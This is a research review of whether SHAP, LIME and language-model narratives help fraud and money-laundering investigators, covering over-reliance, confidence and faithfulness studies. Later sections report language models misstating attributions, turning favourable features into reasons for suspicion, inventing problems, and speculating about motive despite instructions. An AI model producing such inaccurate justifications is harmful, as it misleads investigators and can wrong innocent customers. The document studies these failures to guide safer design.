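Chance seems at least as likely an explanation for the low accuracy in the score arm of the 2021 study. That arm had only 200 payments, and its difference from the data-only arm would not have been significant at the usual threshold. If accuracy there was low by chance, that one result would explain both the apparent harm from the score and the apparent recovery with explanations. The analysts also had more practice by the second study, because they had already worked with scores and explanations in the first.

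### How far to trust the null result

The 2024 experiment didn't find a benefit, but that doesn't show there isn't one. Its three participants were the retailer's entire team of fraud analysts, so the results describe that team well but may not apply to others. With so few people, one analyst's habits can also strongly affect the average, and if explanations helped one analyst and distracted another, the two effects could cancel out. Amarasinghe and colleagues still found the slowdown after adjusting for differences between the analysts, but this adjustment can't show how other analysts would have behaved.

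The fixed order is a more serious problem. All the analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score, and then with explanations, so the effects of practice, fatigue or boredom could be mistaken for an effect of what the screen showed. Practice would tend to make the later arms faster, which suggests that the explanations did slow the analysts down. But TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, when the format was new, and the placebos came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore the panel. TreeSHAP's 16 seconds could therefore partly be the time it takes to get used to any explanation.

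Statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, was also limited. It was almost 70% for detecting the slowdown with explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave no figure for dollar regret, which varies more because a few large payments can make up most of the total. They tested a wide range of cost settings, for example setting the cost of a missed fraud at between one and six times its value, and found no significant difference under any setting.

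*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 90% intervals for dollar regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. Combining these gives a rough range for the effect of TreeSHAP, from lowering dollar regret by 2.4 points to raising it by 3.4. The experiment could therefore have missed a benefit that many companies would pay for, since a 2.4-point reduction would cut the retailer's losses from wrong decisions by about a quarter. For LIME, the range runs from lowering dollar regret by about 1 point to raising it by about 6.

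So the experiment alone can't rule out a useful benefit, but other kinds of evidence strengthen the case against a large one. Martin and colleagues replaced the analysts with machine-learning models trained to recognise fraud from the information on the analysts' screens. If an explanation contains useful information that is hard to find in the payment data and the score, a model given that explanation should do better. None of the explanations produced a significant improvement, although this test was small too.

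*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from many fields. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the AI's prediction alone, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. All three experiments described here used that design, so Haag's results are separate evidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy from any of eight versions of SHAP in a study of 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts.

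This pattern makes sense because an attribution can help only by pointing out something the reviewer would have missed or by showing that the model's score has a poor basis. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model was using the same signals as the analysts. If so, experienced analysts looking at a single payment would gain little from having those signals pointed out.

### From card fraud to money laundering

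Whether the same is true of laundering investigators depends largely on how much they would otherwise miss. A fraud analyst decides in about a minute. Nahimana and Gaba assume 20 minutes for each laundering alert, in a calculation they label hypothetical. If reading an attribution always takes 16 seconds, the delay hardly matters in a 20-minute review. If it lengthens every review by the same proportion as TreeSHAP did, it would add about six minutes. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, so the fraud studies don't give a bank reason to expect either a slowdown or a time saving.

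The best reason to think that attributions might work better for laundering than the fraud experiments suggest is that laundering investigations take longer, so showing the investigator where to start could save more time. The fraud analysts could look through most of a payment's details in a minute, so a hint about where to look helped them less.

The features in a laundering model may do little to show investigators where to look. A card-fraud feature often corresponds to one thing on the screen, such as the billing address, while a laundering feature may summarise hundreds of transactions. If an attribution gives a large share to "total cash over three months", the investigator still has to find the deposits that matter. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* notes that no single indicator is enough to identify an account that moves money for criminals. The investigator has to recognise a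 combination of indicators, but standard SHAP splits the credit for a combination among its parts.

Laundering cases also often involve other people's accounts. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reviews many methods that look for laundering in the connections between accounts. The fraud analysts reviewed one payment at a time, so their results are weak evidence about explanations that must direct an investigator to a third party's account. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* adds that these networks change over time, and that missing or unreliable evidence can substantially change how risky a case looks. An investigator might therefore have to check whether the model's reason is still true, which a list of feature attributions doesn't help with.

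Most laundering alerts turn out to be harmless, and attributions seem less suited to clearing a case than to confirming a suspicion. Martin and colleagues asked three of the fraud analysts to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each feature was for recognising various kinds of fraud and signs of legitimacy. The features in the explanations averaged a little over 2 for fraudulent payments and about 1.2 for legitimate ones. The analysts explained that when a payment is legitimate, all of its features matter about equally. An investigator who closes a laundering alert similarly has to be satisfied that nothing important is wrong anywhere in the account, which a list of the top six features can't show.

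Fraud analysts and laundering investigators also see different parts of the model's output. The fraud analysts mostly saw payments with middling scores, because software handled the clearest cases. Explaining why a model is unsure may be less useful than explaining why it is confident. Laundering investigators who see the highest-scoring customers might therefore find attributions more useful, but also harder to disagree with.

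The lack of confirmed outcomes makes it harder to measure whether explanations help investigators. Calculating dollar regret requires knowing which payments were fraudulent and what each mistake cost. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that laundering has no direct victims, so it can stay undetected for longer than card fraud. There is also no agreed dollar cost for failing to report a launderer or for filing an unnecessary SAR. If a bank instead measures accuracy as agreement with its earlier decisions, and the model learned from those decisions, explanations could appear to improve accuracy just by making investigators follow the model.

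The analysts in the 2024 experiment told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, which they didn't get during the experiment. With feedback, they might have learned when to trust the explanations. Laundering investigators would have much less opportunity to learn this, even after years of using SHAP, so in this respect the experiment resembled laundering work more than ordinary fraud work.

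*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) used data from a large Norwegian insurer to predict which claims the company would later report for suspected laundering. Adding the results of fraud investigations to the training data substantially improved the predictions, so fraud and laundering probably share some patterns of behaviour. Findings about which features matter for fraud are therefore more likely to apply to laundering, but the study doesn't show that people use explanations in the same way for both.

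The finding most likely to apply to laundering is that reviewers can welcome an explanation without making better decisions. It appeared among professionals using real data, and the longer cases and missing outcomes in laundering work wouldn't make investigators better at judging whether they had improved. The exact effects on time and accuracy are much less likely to apply. Banks shouldn't assume that showing investigators SHAP or LIME explanations improves their decisions, but the fraud studies don't justify removing the explanations either, especially if investigators use them to plan a long search.

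A direct test of SHAP or LIME explanations would be practical. Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, randomly assigned 52 anti-money-laundering employees of a bank in Georgia to work with or without a language-model assistant. Their tasks included tracing who owned a company and assessing the risk of a new customer. The experiment didn't involve SHAP or LIME, but it shows that a bank can make enough staff available for such a test.

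Suppose a similar team reviewed alerts using the model's score, with an attribution in one group and without it in the other, and a panel of senior investigators decided the right answers. The bank would need roughly 900 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. At 20 minutes per alert, the reviews would take about 600 hours, or less than 12 hours for each of 52 investigators. The bank would need somewhat more alerts to allow for differences between investigators, and many more to find out whether the attribution helps with the rare alerts that the model gets badly wrong.

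## Confidence, trust and over-reliance

The fraud experiments measured how often reviewers were right and what their mistakes cost. A bank also needs to know what its investigators do when the model is wrong, because catching the model's mistakes is one of the main reasons for having a person review alerts.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it:

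| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and overriding wrong ones.

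The harm from over-reliance depends on the model's recommendation. If the investigator accepts a wrong recommendation to report, the bank files a SAR on an innocent customer, whereas accepting a wrong recommendation to close the alert leaves a launderer unreported. A screen that shows only a score makes no explicit recommendation, so a researcher would have to choose which score counts as a recommendation.

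Trust is an attitude and may not match reliance, which is behaviour. An investigator who distrusts the model may still follow it when the alert queue is long. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

Researchers often use "automation bias" to mean giving too much weight to a machine's output and too little to evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in settings such as aviation found that it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems* gives a banking example of overlooked problems. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia was fined A$700 million in 2018 for failing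 to report more than 53,000 transactions above the reporting threshold, and according to the paper, analysts didn't escalate anomalies because they assumed the system was reliable. The four outcomes in the table don't cover this kind of mistake, because there is no recommendation to accept or override.

They also don't show whether the model caused a mistake. An investigator who accepts a wrong recommendation to close an alert might have closed it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person's own first judgement matches the advice. Many researchers therefore record a judgement before showing the advice, then count how often people switch to the advice. Researchers can also randomly assign people to see the explanation or not. If both groups receive the same recommendations and the group with explanations accepts more of the wrong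 ones, the explanations are the likely cause.

### How steady accuracy can hide over-reliance

Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer works through them without explanations, and a similar reviewer works through them with explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 120 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
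| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 120 + 30 = 150 | 135 + 15 = 150 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |

The explanations led investigators to accept 15 more correct recommendations and 15 more wrong ones, so accuracy didn't change. But the benefit and the harm may not be equally important. If all 30 recommendations were to close an alert, the bank avoided 15 needless reports and missed 15 launderers.

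The reviewer also became worse at telling good advice from bad when given explanations. Without explanations, the reviewer accepted 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. With explanations, the reviewer accepted 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the model from how well they distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

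How often reviewers accept a model's recommendations is, by itself, a poor measure of their accuracy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who accepts 70% of its recommendations could be right anywhere from 45% to 95% of the time, depending on which ones they accept. At 85% acceptance, the range is 60% to 90%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes how the range narrows as acceptance rises, until a reviewer who accepts every recommendation is as accurate as the model.

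*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the pattern. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). People overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance.

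Explanations also improved accuracy, but mainly because participants followed the AI more, and it was right more often than they were. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, which is worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, but each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

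Following the model more often would not always help an investigator. In Batista and de Castro's test data, investigators had dismissed 64% of the alerts that the model flagged for reporting. Suppose an explanation made investigators ten percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation to report. For every 100 recommendations, they would accept ten more, about four for alerts that the original investigators had reported and six for alerts they had dismissed.

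Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined assessment. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice any more likely to be right. When the two assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Showing investigators several risk scores, or the output of both SHAP and LIME, might therefore make them too sure of an alert when the scores or explanations agree.

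### Eight versions of SHAP

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published the largest of the SHAP experiments described here, with 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and real card payments. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

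The screen always showed the model's score, where that score ranked among other cases, and the case's data. Participants saw cases in random order, some without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of SHAP that differed only in their baseline. They didn't know which version they were seeing. The random order avoids a weakness of the 2024 fraud experiment, which used a fixed order.

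The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. They are relative to no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and to the average explanation for clarity. The approximate 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Baseline | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
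| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy. Three versions raised confidence, with an odds ratio of about 1.5. For a reviewer who felt strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation, that would mean about 50% with one. The version in the last row also seems to have raised confidence, but its result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the eight versions tested.

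The claim in the paper's summary that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is a little too strong. All eight estimates are above 1, but four of the intervals include 1 (no change).

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest. They tended to find the zero and uniform baselines confusing, especially the zero baseline. Explanations didn't speed up the typical review. The median review time was about 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with the uniform one.

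If a bank asked staff which version made them most confident and chose that one, it would probably end up with the conditional or counterfactual baseline. This experiment gives no reason to expect better decisions from either.

### What higher confidence shows

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that higher confidence without higher accuracy signals a severe risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but they didn't report how often participants accepted wrong advice. Participants may have accepted more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, as in the invented example. Or they may have made the same decisions as before and felt surer of them, in which case over-reliance didn't change.

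Some of the extra confidence might have been useful. If people became surer mainly about their correct decisions, a bank could send low-confidence decisions to a second reviewer. Other researchers could check whether this happened. They could also calculate over-reliance directly, because the public data include each decision and the model's prediction.

Participants were less likely to be right the further the model's score was from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). This suggests that they relied on the score, but it doesn't prove that the score misled them, because cases that a model gets wrong may also be hard for people. Participants were also less confident when the model was uncertain and when its score was further from the truth.

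The intervals for accuracy are also wide. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, the conditional version could have lowered that to about 73% or raised it to about 85%. Nobody detected a benefit, but the explanations could still raise or lower accuracy by enough to matter to a bank.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. The analysis pooled all five datasets, so its results for SHAP combine judgements about payments with judgements about pregnancies. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The study found no improvement in decisions, which does little to promote that software, but other groups should still repeat the experiment.

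Other studies also found that confidence and accuracy can part ways. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| AI's answer shown | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| Explanation added | 48.8% | 3.81 |

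The AI's answer improved people's accuracy without raising their confidence, and the explanation raised only their confidence. The explanations were either text written by a language model or heatmaps of the puzzle, so the effect also occurs with explanations other than SHAP.

Explanations don't always have a measurable effect on people's confidence or decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions, and explanations about fairness did not significantly change their confidence or their agreement with the AI. Amarasinghe and colleagues expected explanations to make fraud analysts confident enough to escalate fewer payments, but the escalation rate didn't change significantly.

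Confidence may still be a warning sign of over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical professionals working with AI in pathology and found that those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted decisions tended to rely on the AI more. It is unclear which causes which, because agreeing with the AI could itself make someone feel confident. More experienced professionals relied on the AI less, which protects against bad advice but can also mean ignoring good advice.

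### Quality metrics and human benefit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether computed metrics, such as the deletion and insertion tests, predicted which explanations people would find clear or feel confident about. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People tended to feel less confident about explanations that concentrated the score in a few features, although designers often assume these are easier to read.

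The zero baseline had the best deletion result and the worst clarity rating. The version that compares each case with others in a chosen score range had the best insertion result and the most concentrated explanations, but participants tended to find it confusing. Joint-marginal was the clearest version, but it is also especially likely to create accounts that can't exist.

This is good evidence that a bank can't use such metrics to predict how its staff will react. It is weaker evidence that the metrics are unrelated to usefulness, because feeling confident about an explanation isn't a benefit in itself. Accuracy also barely differed between versions, so there was little improvement to predict.

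In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly by controlling how faithful the explanations were. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether the line contained a short peak or a short dip. A highlight marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. It covered exactly the right place for some participants and was partly off target for others. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answer for new charts, where guessing would be right half the time.

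| Share of the highlight on target | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, but not every drop in it had a clear effect. Predictions were close to guessing at both 70% and 55% faithfulness, and the difference between 100% and 85% could have been chance. Around four in ten people in the two worst groups still believed they understood the AI, so an investigator's sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

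Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers. Eleven of those 23 couldn't name the pattern the AI was using, and nine of them named a wrong one. A faithful explanation therefore seems necessary for understanding but far from sufficient.

These percentages don't translate directly into scores for SHAP or LIME. But on Pousette and Rosendal's simulated bank accounts, each method's top ten features included fewer than half of the true top ten. A small improvement in faithfulness might not help investigators if the explanations are still too inaccurate to learn from.

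*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by how well it serves a specific purpose, such as improving a model or helping people know when to rely on it. It describes an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals adjusted a model's training data. Those who saw both SHAP-based explanations and summaries of the data improved the model more than those who saw only one. SHAP could therefore be useful to a bank's developers even if it doesn't help investigators with individual alerts.

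Kenny and colleagues also propose using language models in place of human test users. In their version of the healthcare experiment, 12 of 14 language models tended to rank the explanations in the same order as people had, but the agreement was reliable for only five. A bank could use such tests to discard poor designs cheaply, but they wouldn't show whether a tired investigator accepts bad advice.

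### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis found mixed results across the 22 studies they reviewed. They list feature-based explanations, the kind SHAP and LIME produce, as having no effect on appropriate reliance, but cite only two studies for this. Twenty of the 22 studies used participants without relevant expertise.

However, explanations reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of accepting its answer. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't bother.

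Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in large mazes, where finding the exit without help took a lot of effort, but it didn't reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. The benefit was greater when the explanation was easier to check. A highlighted line worked better than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

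Laundering investigations are harder than card-fraud reviews, so they meet the first of these conditions better. But a SHAP list has nothing like the wall to make an error visible. A restaurant owner and a launderer with the same cash deposits could get the same list. To find out that the model is wrong about the restaurant owner, the investigator has to check whether the restaurant's takings explain the cash, which is the original task.

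Attributions make some mistakes easier to check. If the model relied on an outdated income figure, or on a transfer abroad that was really a data error, the investigator can quickly show that the input was wrong. Attributions are therefore more likely to reveal errors in the data than poor inferences from accurate data.

Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit in a task where people could check the reasoning. They gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time:

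| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. The explanations probably helped because each question contained everything needed to answer it, so people could check the written argument against it line by line.

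Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a misprint. The gain in accuracy is therefore better established than the gain in corrections.

The same kind of explanation did badly in a separate experiment on visual puzzles with 100 people. Those who saw the language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities instead. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Whether a fluent explanation helps or misleads people may depend on whether they can test it against the evidence.

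### Changing the work around the explanation

Banks can also reduce over-reliance by changing when investigators see the model's output. Raees and Papangelis found favourable results for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. For example, an investigator might have to record a provisional decision before seeing the model's score.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing made people accept both wrong and correct advice less often. Participants did best with the screen designs they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose a design by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective one.

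The effort needed to override an AI also affects over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If investigators can close an alert from a drop-down list, as one of Oztas's interviewees described, but must write a case to escalate it, accepting a wrong recommendation to close is much easier than overriding it. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning for either decision would reduce the difference in effort.

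Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's advice seemed to influence final judgements more when the medical professionals were short of time. Experiments without the time pressure of an alert queue may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a bank.

People may need feedback to learn to use explanations well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.3 standard deviations better, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

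This comparison is only suggestive. Just ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. But it fits the finding that people need a way to check an explanation, because feedback lets them learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany the model's mistakes.

A bank could partly make up for the lack of feedback in laundering work by mixing in past alerts that a panel of senior investigators had already decided, including some on which the model was wrong. Investigators would be told the panel's answer after making their own decision. The bank could also measure over-reliance by counting how many of the model's wrong recommendations each investigator accepted. The panel could still make the same mistakes as the model, especially if the model was trained partly on the panel members' past decisions.

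## Replacing the chart with words, patterns and evidence

Banks can also replace the attribution chart, which gives the investigator feature names and numbers, with explanations meant to be closer to the reasons an investigator would write down. The table applies these alternatives to the invented customer who has a new account, deposited €40,000 in cash, sent money abroad and got a score of 0.90. In this example, the bank raises an alert at 0.50 and the customer owns a restaurant.

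| Format | What the investigator might see |
|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Cash deposits +0.450, transfers abroad +0.325, new account +0.075 |
| Feature groups | Cash moved abroad +0.775, new account +0.075 |
| Narrative explanation | "This new account received an unusually large amount of cash and then sent money abroad, which may indicate laundering." |
| Cited evidence | Supporting: €40,000 in cash (transactions 1–10), €35,000 sent abroad two days later (transaction 11). Contradicting: the customer owns a restaurant (customer file). Missing: an invoice for the transfer. |
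| Counterfactual explanation | Without the transfers abroad, the score would be 0.35 and there would be no alert. |
| Similar past cases | Two restaurants with the same pattern. The bank reported one and closed the other after seeing supplier invoices. |

### Grouping features by typology

The smallest change is to group the features. The Dutch Banking Association does this in an example that gives 80% for total cash credited, 15% for round amounts and 3% for total cash debited. The white paper also suggests mapping features to laundering risks, so that the investigator can see which typology they indicate.

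Mapping the reasons for an alert to a pattern gives the investigator something to test. In the invented alert, "cash moved abroad" replaces two separate reasons that each have many innocent explanations. The bank can also show how often each group of reasons has appeared in past alerts and how often those alerts led to SARs.

Compliance staff can use the same mapping to check which risks the model covers. They add up the SHAP values for one risk across all alerts and divide the total by the alert threshold to estimate how many alerts that risk accounts for. If the SHAP values for the structuring features totaled 40 in a month and the threshold was 0.8, structuring would account for about 50 alerts.

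But the typology label comes from the bank's mapping, not from the model. A bank might map both cash credited and round amounts to structuring, which would turn the association's example into "structuring 95%". Ten deposits of €3,000 produce the same cash total as one deposit of €30,000, but only the ten smaller deposits look like structuring.

Like the SHAP chart, the 0.775 in the invented alert doesn't show that the combination of cash and transfers mattered to the model.

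The white paper puts features that lower the score in a separate category when it assesses which risks a model covers. This separation would also help investigators, because a restaurant's regular deposits would appear as a reason against suspicion instead of reducing the total for cash.

### A narrative for suspected money mules

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has used a language model to turn SHAP values into text for its investigators. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes the system, which looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on.

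The system first scores each customer with a model built from decision trees, using 280 features such as activity in the past week relative to the past six months. OCBC trained the model on 2,176 customer records, most of them mules identified through police seizure orders or the bank's own investigations, and added unlabelled customers as examples of harmless behaviour. TreeSHAP then computes each feature's contribution, and the software keeps the ten largest. Finally, the language model turns these ten into a short list of red flags, each with a reason and the names of the features behind it.

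The detector scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and investigators can review about 100. Over a month of live use, they confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules rose from roughly 130 to 270.

These figures are good evidence that the detector works, but not that the narratives help investigators. OCBC did not compare investigators with and without narratives, and it published no review times. It also counted an alert as correct when an investigator confirmed it, and investigators could see the narrative when they decided. A persuasive narrative could therefore raise the success rate even if the detector found no more mules. The better detector probably accounts for most of the rise, but the published figures can't separate the two effects.

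OCBC collected feedback from its team of three investigators. An early version of the system showed them SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret because they had to know how the model defined each feature, such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". A narrative could instead describe a sudden jump in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. The investigators reported that narratives helped them form a first hypothesis sooner and drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they might not normally monitor. This feedback is useful evidence about the wording because it comes from people who do the job, but nobody checked whether the narratives made them faster or more accurate.

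The bank also compared three language models on 20 alerts. Raters who didn't know which model had written each narrative scored it from 1 to 5:

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with a known typology | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable in a write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

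OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and fastest of the three models but left out more than Qwen did. The models' most common errors were exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between money coming in and going out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show whether a narrative makes an innocent customer look guilty.

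One of the two narratives that OCBC published suggests how that could happen. It describes an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and raises the possibility of "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The detector's most influential feature is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the language model probably mistook a 32-year-old person for a 32-year-old business or account. It also speculated about motive, despite instructions not to. The output format has places for red flags, reasons and evidence, but none for an innocent explanation.

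### How often narratives misstate the attribution

The best error rates come from outside money laundering. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. Each narrative had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims, and the researchers compared them with the SHAP output:

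| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the language model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. When all three features favoured a student, two of the models invented problems, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

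An error in this direction could do harm in a bank. Suppose the restaurant owner deposits cash on the same days every week, and this regularity lowers the score. A language model's justification of the alert might describe the regularity as a sign of an organised scheme. The investigator would then have a false reason to report the alert instead of a reason to close it.

Language models also added reasons that the predictive model had never used. The researchers told GPT-4o mini that students' health played no part in the predictions, but it still mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in fair or poor health. Nearly half of those mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. If a bank gives a language model a customer's nationality as background, the model could cite it as a reason for suspicion.

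Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but small error rates add up in longer narratives. If each feature has a 1.4% chance of an error in direction, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a narrative covering ten features has about a 13% chance of containing at least one such error, assuming errors are independent. Some banks will also prefer a smaller model that runs on their own hardware, as OCBC's does, so customer data stays inside the bank.

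Automatic checks can remove many of the errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with the worst of four batches, in which about 30 of 100 narratives contradicted the SHAP values. Software extracted each feature's value, direction and rank from the narratives, compared them with the SHAP table, and sent any errors back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for rewriting. At the end, only three narratives still contradicted the SHAP values. Adding another step to make the text flow better made the stated order of feature importance less accurate on four of the five datasets.

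*How good is my story?* (2024), which introduced this kind of check, found it fairly reliable. The checker caught every narrative the researchers had deliberately corrupted and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct ones.

But the check covers only value, direction and rank. The narrative for the invented alert would pass, even though the word "then" implies that the cash arrived before the transfers left, which no SHAP value can show. OCBC's sentence about established accounts might pass too, because the check doesn't test what the language model infers from a feature. A bank would have to compare those inferences with the customer's records.

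### Whether readable text leads to better decisions

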